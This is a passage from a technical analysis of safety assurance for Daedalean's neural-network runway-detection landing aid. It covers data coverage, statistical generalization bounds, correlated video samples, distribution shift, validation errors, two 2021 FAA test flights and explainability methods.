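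Balduzzi and colleagues present the W-shaped process as a way to obtain performance guarantees for the finished system, and several of its steps measure the product directly. A team that keeps perfect records but trains a poor network should fail at learning process verification. In a 2021 statement to Aviation Today, Luuk van Dijk, Daedalean's chief executive, who co-wrote both reports, warned against treating certification as a "paper hurdle". He said that a company should first build something safe and have its own engineers try to prove otherwise, and added that the regulator has the last word.

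This is a good answer for the premises that developers can measure. It is much weaker for the operating conditions and the tolerance of errors, where the process requires one person to make a judgement and another to review it, but can't ensure that either is right. The missing test set also matters because it would have been the most independent test of the product.

An alternative is to start from the properties that a safe product must have. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study by GE researchers for the FAA, do this for a hypothetical system that uses cameras and a neural network to align an aircraft with the runway's centreline after touchdown. They assume the strictest assurance level, A, and build their argument on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering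 as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit:

- intent: the defined behaviour is what the users and the aircraft actually need
- correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions
- innocuity: anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Innocuity directly addresses the hangar problem, and the mapping to DO-178C has no good equivalent. Even if the network scores well on the test set, an applicant would have to argue that whatever else it has learned does no harm. The approach still needs much of the same evidence, because Paul and colleagues also rely on premises about training, data and foreseeable operating conditions. If the engineers overlooked the wet runway, the argument for correctness would have the same gap.

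## What can a finite set of runway images prove about landings never seen?

Whatever form the safety argument takes, the developers must use the images they have to draw conclusions about landings nobody has filmed. For the runway extractor, Daedalean had more than 200,000 labelled photographs from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and about 30,000 synthetic images. The photographs come in long sequences, since an approach takes about 90 seconds and a camera taking six images a second records 540 of them. If every approach were that long, 200,000 photographs would cover about 370 landings.

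### How Daedalean gathered and separated the images

The engineers mounted their cameras on rented and partner aircraft and saved every image uncompressed, in the format that the VLS processes in flight. For the FAA project, they made three more two-hour flights in Florida, where they were going to demonstrate the system. They recorded over 40 approaches, 25 of them to a single runway at Sebastian Municipal Airport. These flights supplied about a tenth of all the photographs.

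Annotators marked the runway once in each image, and software calculated both the detector's box and the extractor's six parameters from that marking. At 20 seconds an image, marking 200,000 images takes about 1,100 hours. Synthetic images require much less work. Daedalean's Imaginator software builds three-dimensional scenes from flight surveys, or from terrain heights and aerial photographs. It can render a runway from any position in any chosen weather and light, and imitate lens defects and sensor noise. The labels are exact because the software itself places the runway in the scene. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that such images do not strictly come from the system's operating conditions, however realistic they look to a person.

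Daedalean also cropped, rotated and mirrored the training images, changed their brightness and colour, and warped them slightly to simulate a different camera position. This produced about 100 million training samples, or roughly 500 for each original. The variants can make a network less sensitive to brightness or camera angle, but they add no new runways or airfields.

The developers used about 85% of the images for training. They kept six validation sets of about 2,000 images each, and the sets differ in how closely they resemble the training images.

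| Validation set | Relation to the training images | What the score can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | Often from the same approaches | Accuracy on near-copies of training images |
| Random synthetic images | From the same synthetic collection | How close the synthetic images are to real ones |
| Whole approaches at Buochs, Brno and a Florida airfield (three sets) | Other approaches at the same places | Accuracy on a new landing at a familiar runway |
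| Excluded runways | None | Accuracy on a runway the network has never seen |

The set of random photographs is the weakest evidence of the four. An aircraft that covers the operating range in 90 seconds moves about 6 m between images, so a validation image may have a nearly identical training image on either side. A network that had memorised its training images would still do well. Balduzzi and colleagues make this point and expect the score on this set to be close to the training score.

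The excluded runways are the best test of whether the network can guide a landing somewhere new, and its errors were clearly larger there than elsewhere. But 2,000 images are only about as many as four approaches would produce.

### Which conditions the images cover

To find the conditions that the images leave out, Balduzzi and colleagues count the images in each cell of the operating conditions. They make the cells by dividing each continuous condition, such as distance, into *n* equal intervals. If there are *m* continuous conditions, and others such as season that take a fixed number of values |D₁|, |D₂| and so on, the number of cells is

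cells = nᵐ × |D₁| × |D₂| × …

The coverage ratio is the share of these cells that contain at least one image. Dividing each condition for the aircraft's position into ten intervals gave 1,000 cells, and the training and validation images together filled about 700 of them. The total of 1,000 implies three conditions, presumably distance, descent angle and sideways deviation. Each cell would then be about 315 m long, half a degree high and one degree wide.

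A coverage ratio of 70% means little without knowing how finely the grid divides each condition. With one interval per condition, the grid has a single cell, and any data set covers it completely. Finer grids lower the ratio. One image is also enough to fill a cell, whether or not the network can learn anything from it. If the engineers added the three angles that describe where the camera points, also in ten intervals each, the grid would have a million cells, and 200,000 photographs could fill at most about a fifth of them. Adding weather, season or terrain would increase the number of cells further.

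Most of the photographs come from ordinary approaches, with the aircraft close to the centreline and descending at 3.5° to 4.5°. Few come from aircraft that are both steep and far off to one side, or that are close to the runway and pointing well away from it. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that these situations are dangerous to fly, which is a good reason not to collect the images. But the images are still needed, because an aircraft that has strayed into such a position depends more on correct guidance than one on a normal approach.

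Other gaps have nothing to do with danger. The data lacked desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 m, and contained too little bad weather. It also had gaps where the sun was more than 70° above the horizon, but Balduzzi and colleagues consider these unimportant because the sun affects the camera practically the same way at 70° as at 90°. This is a reasonable engineering judgement, and it shows that not every gap is a problem, so someone has to decide which ones matter.

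The 70% figure excludes altered or synthetic images, which could fill many of the empty cells. But the evidence for those cells would then depend on how well a rendered runway can substitute for a photographed one.

Filling every cell can also conflict with matching real operations. Most real approaches are ordinary, so a representative sample contains few unusual ones. In slides on its Machine Learning Application Approval project, EASA calls the balance between representativeness and diversity "a delicate task" and notes a lack of tools designed to check whether data are complete and representative.

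### From a test score to a guarantee

Good coverage doesn't show that the network works. For that, engineers need to relate the error they have measured to the error they can't measure. Take the simplest loss, which is 1 if the network's answer is wrong by more than some tolerance and 0 if it isn't. The in-sample error E_in is then the share of wrong answers on the images in hand. The expected error E_out is the share over all the images the system could meet, with each kind of image weighted by how often it occurs. The generalization gap is the difference:

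gap = E_out − E_in

Nobody can compute E_out, but for a network that is already fixed, probability theory limits how far away it can be. Let L₁ to Lₙ be the losses on *n* test images, all between 0 and 1, drawn independently from the same distribution the system will face. Their average is E_in, and each has the expected value E_out. For any positive number *s*,

P(E_in − E_out ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) · E[e^(s·Σ(Lᵢ − E_out))] ≤ e^(−snε + ns²/8)

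The step to the middle expression is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average. The next step needs independence, because only then does the expectation split into *n* separate factors. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8) for a loss between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is smallest when s = 4ε, which gives e^(−2nε²). Errors in the other direction obey the same limit, so the probability of a gap larger than ε either way is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives Hoeffding's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

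|E_out − E_in| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 images and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. If the network gets 2% of the test images wrong, engineers can be 99% confident that its expected error is below 3.6%. The formula doesn't include the network's size, so the bound is the same whether the network has ten weights or ten million.

Because *n* is under a square root, halving the gap takes four times as many images. If the network makes no errors, engineers can calculate a tighter bound. With a true error rate of *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so 10,000 images without an error would show with 99% confidence that *p* is below about 0.05%. To show with the same confidence that *p* is below one in a million, engineers would need 4.6 million independent images without an error.

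If a team compares *k* finished networks on the test set and keeps the best, it needs the bound to hold for all *k* at once, and δ has to be shared among them:

|E_out − E_in| ≤ √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 100 candidates, the gap for 10,000 images grows modestly, from 1.6 to 2.2 points. It grows much more if developers look at the result, redesign the network and test again. The number of networks they might have ended up with is then far larger than the number they tried, and is hard to count.

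### Why the training images can't supply the guarantee

Testing on held-out data uses up labelled images that could have helped train the network, and it doesn't explain why the network generalizes. Many researchers have therefore looked for guarantees based on the training data and the network itself. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, CoDANN considered both approaches.

Training picks one network out of an enormous number of possible ones, so the bound must allow for all of them. The classical measure of how many there are in effect is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of networks can sort into two classes in every possible way. Up to a constant, the gap is then at most

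√( (VC dimension × ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n )

For ordinary deep networks, the VC dimension is at least of the order of the number of weights, and one copy of the runway extractor has about 2.25 million weights. With 200,000 training images, and leaving out the constant, the formula gives a gap of about 12, or 1,200 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. This calculation only illustrates the scale, since the extractor estimates quantities and does not sort images into classes. A lecture at the University of Washington in autumn 2025 still presented vacuous results as a basic defect of VC bounds. It also covered a second defect, which is that networks of a given design have the same VC dimension whether they have learned true labels or memorised random ones. The bound therefore can't explain why only networks that have learned true labels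 do well on new images.

A tighter approach is to ask how briefly someone could describe the trained network. If *b* bits are enough, in a code chosen before training, it is one of at most 2ᵇ networks. Putting k = 2ᵇ into the earlier formula gives

gap ≤ √( (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points from 200,000 independent images with δ = 0.01, the description would have to fit into about 5,800 bits, or 720 bytes, but the extractor takes up more than two million bytes at one byte per weight.

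PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from a single description to probabilities. Before training, the researchers choose a distribution *P* over possible networks. After training, they choose a distribution *Q* centred on networks that fit the data. The bound on the average gap depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *Q* has moved from *P*:

gap ≤ √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

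Lecture notes from MIT explain that the result is useful if there are many equally good solutions and they lie close to where *P* already has most of its probability. This favours networks whose weights can change a little without harming performance, which also compress well.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, combined PAC-Bayes with compression for networks that classify photographs into a thousand categories. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, they guaranteed an accuracy above 5% for a network that reached 65% on validation images. This was progress, since guessing gives 0.1%, but such a guarantee is too weak to justify approving a landing aid.

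Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend using held-out data to obtain the guarantee, and complexity-based bounds to check whether a network is too complex for its data. They compare the first to testing a program and the second to analysing its code. They only had time to do the calculation on held-out data.

### The guarantees for the landing system

The extractor's errors are in pixels and degrees and have no upper limit, so a bound for losses between 0 and 1 does not apply directly. Balduzzi and colleagues divide each error by the standard deviation that the network itself reports for that image. If the network estimates its own uncertainty correctly, the resulting normalized errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then assume that these errors follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of *n* independent errors has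 a standard deviation of σ/√n, so with probability 1 − δ it differs from μ by at most

ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives probabilities under the normal curve. Nobody knows σ, so they assume only that it is below 5. They set δ to 10⁻⁷/12, which makes all the statements about the six parameters hold together with a probability above 1 − 10⁻⁷. For *n* they take one million. The formula then gives ε = 0.029. A longer calculation of the same kind provides limits for σ.

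| Parameter | Measured mean | Guaranteed range for the mean | Measured standard deviation | Guaranteed range for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.284 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.570 | 0.370 to 0.739 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.088 | 0.059 to 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.554 to 0.845 |
| Inclination angle | 0.073 | 0.044 to 0.102 | 0.582 | 0.375 to 0.740 |
| Left-right angle | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.646 | 0.464 to 0.789 |
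| Bisector angle | −0.001 | −0.030 to 0.028 | 0.506 | 0.230 to 0.678 |
| Distance to threshold | −0.110 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.731 | 0.581 to 0.863 |

The ranges are narrow because the calculation uses a test set of a million images, which Daedalean did not have. Balduzzi and colleagues measured the means and standard deviations on validation data, then supposed "for the sake of the example (and optimistically)" that a million test images would give the same values. They estimate that collecting the images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that 20 annotators would need about six weeks to label them. This would not be an unreasonable expense for a manufacturer.

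The six validation sets together contained about 12,000 images. With that number in the formula, the range for each mean would be about ±0.26 instead of ±0.03. The range is this wide partly because the limit on σ is very cautious; the measured standard deviations were all below 0.75.

The calculation also left out one runway, on which the errors had a clear bias, probably because there was too little similar training data. Including it would have shifted the simulated glide slope in a later part of the analysis. Balduzzi and colleagues disclose this, and the omission is harmless in an illustration of the method. In a real safety case it would invalidate the guarantee, because the formula applies to images drawn at random, and a set is no longer random once someone has removed a runway because of its results.

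The analysis also assumes that the errors are normally distributed. They followed a normal distribution fairly well in the middle but departed from it at the extremes, where the errors are largest and matter most for safety. Balduzzi and colleagues checked the fit by looking at graphs and say that a full assessment should also use quantitative methods.

Even if every assumption holds, the 10⁻⁷ is the probability that an unlucky choice of test images would make the stated ranges wrong, not the probability of a dangerous error on a landing. The ranges also don't limit errors in pixels or degrees. If the network reports a standard deviation of 50 pixels for a blurred runway and is wrong by 50 pixels, the normalized error is only 1. The guarantee therefore concerns how well the network's uncertainty estimates match its errors on average. A standard deviation below 1 for the normalized error means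 that the network tends to overstate its uncertainty, which is safer than understating it. Four of the six ranges for the mean exclude zero, so small systematic errors remain in those parameters.

### How many of the images are independent?

The million images would come from video at six images a second. If the extractor misjudges a runway's edge because of a shadow, it will probably misjudge it in the next image too, and the two images provide hardly more evidence than one. Statisticians measure this with the autocorrelation ρ(t), the correlation between errors that are *t* images apart. Adding it up gives the integrated autocorrelation time:

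τ = 1 + 2 · (ρ(1) + ρ(2) + ρ(3) + …)

For estimating an average, *n* correlated errors contain about as much information as n/τ independent ones. Balduzzi and colleagues found values of τ between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for the parameters they list, averaged over the real training approaches. Three seconds is 18 images. The values varied a good deal on individual approaches. In an example from Buochs, τ was 0.6 seconds for the left-right angle and 6 seconds for the inclination angle.

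As a rule of thumb, engineers can replace *n* with *n*/τ in Hoeffding's bound to estimate roughly how much correlation weakens it. This isn't a theorem, because the proof requires independence. The table shows the result for 10,000 images with δ = 0.01.

| What counts as one independent sample | Samples in 10,000 images | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each image | 10,000 | 1.6 points |
| 18 images (3 seconds) | about 560 | 6.9 points |
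| 50 images (about 8 seconds) | 200 | 11.5 points |
| A whole approach (540 images) | about 19 | 37 points |

The last row is the right one for some errors. Balduzzi and colleagues subtract the average error of each approach before calculating the autocorrelation, which removes any error that stays the same from two miles out to the end, such as one caused by unusual runway markings. The three seconds therefore describe only how quickly errors fluctuate within one approach, not errors specific to the runway or the day's weather. For those errors, 540 images are close to a single observation. For a claim about runways in general, the sample size is the number of airports, and with 14 airports the same formula allows a gap of more than 43 points.

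Balduzzi and colleagues discuss the correlation in connection with the filter that smooths the pose, and say that a complete analysis would have to account for it. Their guarantees for the network assume that the million images are independent. If only one image in 18 counted as independent, the range for each mean would widen from ±0.03 to about ±0.12. At the same ratio, the range for the 12,000 images Daedalean actually had would be about ±1.1, which is larger than the network's own estimate of its standard deviation. Assuming that σ is below 1 instead of 5 would narrow this to about ±0.2, but the developers would have to justify the assumption.

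The remedy is to use images taken three seconds apart, which requires less labelling but much more flying. Annotators could skip 17 of every 18 images and lose little, but collecting a million images at that spacing would take about 830 hours of approaches. A faster camera wouldn't help because, as Balduzzi and colleagues note, recording 30 images a second would cut the flying for a million images to nine hours but yield less variety. For the same reason, the 100 million altered training images can't replace flights in any of these formulas.

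### When the flights differ from the sample

Every bound so far assumes that the images in service come from the same distribution as the test images. Critics can fairly object that this assumes most of what an applicant is supposed to prove. More data from the same 14 airports would shrink the statistical uncertainty towards zero, but the network could still fail at a different airport.

The size of the problem can be put exactly. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of images, which mathematicians call the total variation distance. For a loss between 0 and 1,

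E_out in service ≤ E_out on the test distribution + d

If 5% of the images in service are of a kind that never occurs in the test distribution, and the rest match it, *d* is 0.05 and the error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than in testing. *d* doesn't depend on the number of test images, so further testing on the test distribution doesn't reduce it.

Even when the test images cover every condition, the measured error depends on how often each condition appears. A network might be wrong on 1% of dry images and 10% of rainy ones. If 2% of the test images show rain, the measured error is about 1.2%. In a place where it rains on 20% of landings, the error is 2.8%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the local weather and have tested enough rainy images to trust the 10% figure. They can also require a good score in every cell, which avoids the need to estimate frequencies.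 For the 1,000 position cells alone, a limit of 1.6 points in each would take 10 million independent images, and somewhat more for all the claims to hold at once.

Defenders of learning assurance acknowledge the problem. Cima and colleagues call a match between the inputs and the distribution identified in development "an essential prerequisite" for any guarantee on unseen data. They propose to meet this prerequisite by design. Developers collect data to match the written operating conditions, and in flight the system withholds guidance if an image doesn't fit those conditions. Similarly, a conventional sensor's accuracy figures hold only within a stated range of temperature or vibration.

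This reply is sound for conditions that someone has named and can measure, such as darkness, low contrast and a position outside the permitted range. In the formula, a monitor that caught 90% of the unfamiliar images would shrink the 5 points to half a point. But the 90% would itself be measured on unfamiliar images that the developers thought to collect. No such figure exists for conditions nobody thought of, such as a wet runway in sunshine. A monitor also doesn't correct wrong proportions, because it should accept a rainy image that is within the operating conditions.

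Engineers have since worked on more direct checks of the network's output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, a satellite navigation technique in which a receiver with more measurements than it needs looks for ones that disagree with the rest. The landing system applies the same check to the network's outputs and rejects those that appear faulty. This has an advantage over checking whether an image resembles the training data, because it can detect inconsistent outputs on any image. It still needs accurate uncertainty estimates, and the evidence that they are accurate comes from a set of runway images.

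Researchers have also applied conformal prediction to runway detection. It replaces the network's single box with a larger one that should contain the runway with a chosen probability. Engineers take *n* labelled images not used in training and measure how much each predicted box must grow to include the true one. They sort these margins from smallest to largest and, to be right with probability 1 − α, use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 999 images and α = 0.05, this is the 950th. The method doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed, which makes it an attractive replacement for the part of the VLS calculation that does. It requires the new image to be interchangeable with the labelled ones, so correlated video and unfamiliar runways weaken its guarantee, as they weaken the older bounds.

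### Data from more runways

Statistics can't make up for missing runways, so developers need images of more runways. When Daedalean did its work, outsiders had no comparable collection to check it against. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) aims to remedy the lack of open data. Its data set, Landing Approach Runway Detection, consists mostly of synthetic images, with a smaller number of frames from real landings. The generator takes imagery from Google Earth, produces the view from an approaching aircraft and calculates the position of the runway's corners from the geometry. People labelled the real frames by hand.

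*LARD 2.0* (2026) extends this to hundreds of major airports with more than one runway, and labels each runway separately. The original LARD already specified an operational design domain (the conditions a system is built to handle), which EASA now lists among its concepts for data-driven AI. The new version concentrates on the approach segment, narrows the cone of permitted positions, divides that cone into parts, and marks each runway as inside the domain or inside an extended one. An engineer can then report separate scores for the two and see how quickly accuracy drops at the edge of the domain.

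According to *LARD 2.0*, its treatment of images with several runways fills a gap in the published definitions. Parallel runways also caused difficulty for the VLS. Someone assembling data needs to know whether an image with two runways counts as one example or two, and whether the network should find both. *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, a paper from the 40th Digital Avionics Systems Conference, argues generally for settling such matters early. It calls for written requirements on the properties of the data, so that the images reflect the system's operating environment.

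A generator also removes the correlation between frames, because it can place the camera somewhere new for every image. Hundreds of airports are a far better basis for claims about unfamiliar runways than 14. But the bounds would then guarantee performance only on images from the generator. To apply the result to an aircraft, engineers still need photographs from real approaches to measure how much the generated images differ from real ones, and those photographs come from video, a few hundred at a time, taken at airports where someone has already flown.

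## How did the network perform on test images and in flight, and can its errors be explained?

The runway extractor's accuracy figures all come from validation images, because Daedalean had no test set for the project. Balduzzi and colleagues expected these images to give a reasonable estimate of performance on new data, including the flights they made in Florida in March 2021. Those flights had several problems that the image results had not indicated.

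### Four attempts at training the detector

The four experiments described earlier trained the runway detector, not the extractor, and Balduzzi and colleagues compare them only by their loss curves. They attribute the second network's poor results on both sets of images to underfitting, the opposite of memorising. In the third experiment, the validation loss levelled off and then rose, so the network had begun to overfit again. The fourth network met the target, and variants of it did no better.

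This illustrates how engineers diagnose a network, but it gives little evidence of how well this one performs. Balduzzi and colleagues give no accuracy figures with the curves, so a reader can't tell how many runways the final detector misses or how often it finds one that isn't there. The second experiment changed the network and the images at once, so when both losses came out higher, the developers could list possible causes (too little data, alterations that were too strong, a network that was too simple, or a search stuck on a poor solution) but couldn't tell which one applied.

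### Errors on held-out images

Balduzzi and colleagues give example figures for the extractor after 275 rounds of training. Training usually runs for at most about 1,000 rounds, so the network that flew may have done somewhat better or worse. Each cell shows the median error, then the 95th-percentile error.

| Validation set | Vanishing point, horizontal (pixels) | Vanishing point, vertical (pixels) | Inclination angle (°) | Left-right angle (°) | Bisector angle (°) | Distance to threshold (pixels) |
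|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 0.6 / 6.4 | 1.6 / 16.8 | 0.4 / 1.7 | 0.4 / 1.8 | 0.6 / 2.2 | 1.6 / 18.3 |
| Random synthetic images | 0.5 / 4.3 | 0.5 / 4.8 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.8 / 7.1 |
| Buochs | 0.5 / 23.0 | 1.0 / 15.9 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 2.0 | 0.6 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 31.9 |
| Florida (Valkaria) | 1.0 / 11.5 | 1.3 / 6.4 | 0.4 / 1.3 | 0.4 / 1.1 | 0.5 / 2.1 | 1.8 / 12.9 |
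| Brno | 0.6 / 5.5 | 6.2 / 52.8 | 0.4 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 1.9 | 5.8 / 51.6 |
| Excluded runways | 2.9 / 130.2 | 16.8 / 292.4 | 0.9 / 3.5 | 1.7 / 6.6 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 17.3 / 312.5 |

On the excluded runways, the median errors in the vanishing point's height and the distance to the threshold are more than ten times those on the random photographs. The two errors are close in most rows, which suggests they are largely the same mistake. The distance to the threshold is measured from the vanishing point, so if the network places the threshold correctly but the vanishing point 17 pixels too high, both numbers are wrong by 17 pixels.

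This mistake affects the descent angle, which depends on how far the threshold lies below the vanishing point. If the errors are in camera pixels and the focal length is 5,000 pixels, as in the earlier pinhole example, an error of 17 pixels is about 0.2°. The 95th-percentile error of 292 pixels is about 3.3°, more than the angle of a typical descent. The pose filter would smooth out some of the error, but not an error that persists from one image to the next.

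Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways, and they suggest collecting data on more runways, simplifying the network or altering the training images more. They also single out the left-right angle for further analysis, because the pose is fairly sensitive to it. On these runways the network's error estimates were also too low for four of the six parameters.

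They are more confident about familiar runways, where they take similar training and validation errors as a sign that the network generalizes well. The Brno results don't fit this well, because the median error in the vanishing point's height was about four times that on the random photographs, even though the developers had trained the network on other approaches there. Their plots of the error distributions include Buochs but not Brno.

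Their search for the worst errors covered both training and validation images and produced three groups:

- **Very distant runways.** The two sides look almost parallel, so a slight error in the angle between them moves the vanishing point a long way.
- **Wrong labels.** In the example they show, the annotator had marked the runway incorrectly and the network had found it correctly.
- **Very close runways.** The picture changes quickly in the last second before the threshold, and the training data may have had too few such images.

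Balduzzi and colleagues say this analysis shows that the worst errors are understood and that there is no unexpected bias. But they illustrate each group with a single image and don't say how many images belong to it. The explanation for distant runways is convincing because it follows from geometry, but it can't account for the poor results on excluded runways unless those images were mostly taken from far away.

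### Two flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew the prototype in a Cessna 182, with two FAA observers invited on board. Daedalean asked them to note whether the outline on the display matched the runway, how far away the system detected the runway, and whether the guidance jittered or dropped out. Engineers and other FAA staff followed the same display from the ground.

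The first flight took off at 12:37 in clear weather with scattered clouds. The second took off at 18:06 so that the pilot would fly in low sun, then dusk. The approach angles ranged from 3° to 8°, and on some approaches the pilot turned hard or strayed from the path on purpose.

| Runway | Training approaches | Test approaches | Result according to the main account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4, first flight | Guidance on all, with lock lost for a few seconds on two |
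| Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4, first flight | Guidance on two, no track of the intended runway on two |
| Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3, second flight | Guidance on all, with distance and altitude slightly too small on the first |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7, second flight | Guidance on all, from 1.4 nautical miles at first and later from shorter distances |
| Orlando Melbourne 9L | 4 | Final landing of each flight | Guidance on the first flight, none in the dark on the second |

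Balduzzi and colleagues give few figures on how far the guidance deviated from the true path. On the first approach, at 4°, the system engaged 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track most of the way. Their only reference was GPS, which they assumed could be wrong by 10 m. An error of 10 m is about 0.1° at the outer operating limit but almost 0.4° at the inner one, measured from the point 1 km beyond the threshold that the system uses for vertical deviation. They also corrected the GPS track afterwards, using the altitude at touchdown. The comparison therefore shows rough agreement but can't establish how accurate the VLS was close to the runway.

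The system lost its lock on the runway during the first flight because its computer was slow and could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds, or on about one camera image in eight. Between runs, the software estimated the runway's position from the rotation of the image, and it lost the runway in hard turns. Balduzzi and colleagues expect faster hardware to make such losses highly unlikely, but they did not fly with it.

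At Vero Beach 12L, a parallel runway came into view before the intended one, and the system failed to establish a stable track of the correct runway. A production version would ask the pilot to confirm the runway. While cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with its two ends. The errors in distance and altitude at 12R came from a slightly wrong runway width in the database. The glide slope was hardly affected, as expected from the geometry, and stayed within 0.3°.

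In the evening, the camera's fixed aperture and maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds made its images darker than what the pilots saw. The distance at which the system engaged decreased as the light faded but stayed above 1 nautical mile at Sebastian. Balduzzi and colleagues consider the guidance still useful on the last approach there, when the runway was barely visible in the image. But they also report that the FAA pilots complained that the system didn't detect the runway in the evening when the pilots could see it. They don't say which approach this was, but the complaint fits the final landing, which took place in light well outside the operating limits.

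### Eighteen approaches or twenty?

The summary counts eighteen approaches, eight on the first flight and ten on the second, or nine and eleven including each flight's final landing. The appendix has telemetry for eleven approaches on the first flight and nine on the second. Both total twenty, but someone seems to have swapped the flights.

The captions only partly support this explanation. The main account describes problems on approaches 2, 4, 6 and 8 of the first flight, and the appendix reports problems on the same four approaches of Flight 2. But the runway names don't match, whichever way the two flights are paired. According to the captions, all nine approaches of Flight 2 were to Vero Beach 12R, while the main account lists only three there.

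The two accounts differ on what the system did. According to the main account, the system detected on approaches 6 and 8 that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance. In the appendix, the captions for approaches 6 and 8 of Flight 2 describe a track outside the runway and erroneous guidance, and add that the current version would easily detect the situation. If these are the same approaches, the prototype gave wrong guidance on two of its first four attempts at an unfamiliar runway. Balduzzi and colleagues treat missing guidance as a minor failure and wrong guidance that looks right as a major one, so the difference affects how serious the result is. They don't reconcile the accounts, but they link to videos of all the approaches, which might show which account is correct.

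### How much the flights can prove

Daedalean's publicity was more enthusiastic than its technical report. In Future Transport-News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021), the company describes a video of eight landings, with sharp rolls meant to make the system lose the runway, and concludes that "VLS won". Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system did lose the runway during such manoeuvres but found it again within seconds. In AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), van Dijk says that the system spotted an unfamiliar runway from almost 5 km. Spotting a runway is easier than guiding an aircraft to it, and the longest engagement distance in the main account is 1.9 nautical miles (about 3.5 km).

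Eighteen approaches are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if none had produced dangerous guidance, engineers could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 15%, because a system that fails on 15% of approaches still has about a 5% chance of completing eighteen without a failure. On the unfamiliar runways, the system failed to track the right runway in two of seven approaches, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 4% to 71%. Both calculations assume that the approaches were independent, but all took place on one day, with one aircraft and one pilot, and the two unfamiliar runways were at the same airport.

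The prototype also differed from the design described in the rest of the report. Its pose filter had extra monitoring logic, and the check for images unlike the training data was switched off. That check might have prevented some of the failures, but this can't be determined from the flights.

Daedalean's engineers analysed the results themselves. The FAA observers were a useful safeguard, but apart from their remark about the evening, the account of the flights doesn't report what they wrote down. An independent reviewer would want the observers' notes, the original recordings and a more accurate reference than GPS.

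The flights do show that the parts could work together in real time on an aircraft, including at a runway the network had never seen. They were also valuable for finding problems that the extractor's error figures can't reveal, such as those caused by a parallel runway, a river with bridges or a wrong runway width. Those figures are calculated on the assumption that each cropped image contains the right runway, and they don't involve the runway database.

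### What counts as an explanation?

Daedalean's engineers could trace most of the flight failures through ordinary checks, such as how often the detector ran or whether a runway's width matched its database entry. The extractor's errors are harder to trace because its output comes from millions of weights with no individual meaning. Cima and colleagues examined what explainability could contribute to tracing them.

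Cima and colleagues started from EASA's preliminary definition of explainability, which requires "understandable and relevant information" on how an application reaches its results. They didn't try to separate explainability from interpretability, because researchers define the two terms in conflicting ways. They classify an explanation by what it explains, who receives it, and how much time and expertise that person needs to understand it.

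An explanation can cover the whole system or a single output. A person can understand a small decision tree at both levels by following its branches. A neural network's weights also determine every output exactly, but nobody can follow millions of calculations. Cima and colleagues argue that learning assurance provides the missing explanation at system level, because the data, the W-shaped process and the mathematics of generalization together explain why the network should work. They consider this a stronger explanation than people can give for their own complex decisions.

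This argument uses the word "explanation" more broadly than EASA's definition, which requires an account of how the network finds a runway. A bound on the average error can justify trusting the network without providing that account. Cima and colleagues accept that the explanation may not satisfy everyone, and that people are better than networks at reasoning about situations outside their training.

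They also reviewed ways of looking inside a network. Engineers can display its learned filters as pictures, but this becomes hard to interpret after the first layer. In AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, one later layer has 384 filters, each with 256 channels. Engineers can also search for an image *x* that makes some internal value *g* as large as possible, with a penalty *R* that keeps the image looking natural:

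x₀ = the *x* that maximises g(x) − R(x)

If the image that most strongly triggers "helicopter" showed something else, researchers would know something was wrong. But the search for such an image has many solutions, and researchers tend to publish the ones that are easiest to interpret. Cima and colleagues recommend these methods only as sanity checks.

Methods for a single output can be simpler because they have less to explain. One of them, LIME, replaces the network *f* near one image with a simple model *g* that a person can read. It looks for the model that minimises

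E(g) = L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in the neighbourhood π of the image, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. For a photograph, the software greys out different patches, records the network's answers and fits a model that uses only a few patches. Researchers used LIME to discover the network that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

### What engineers, investigators and pilots need

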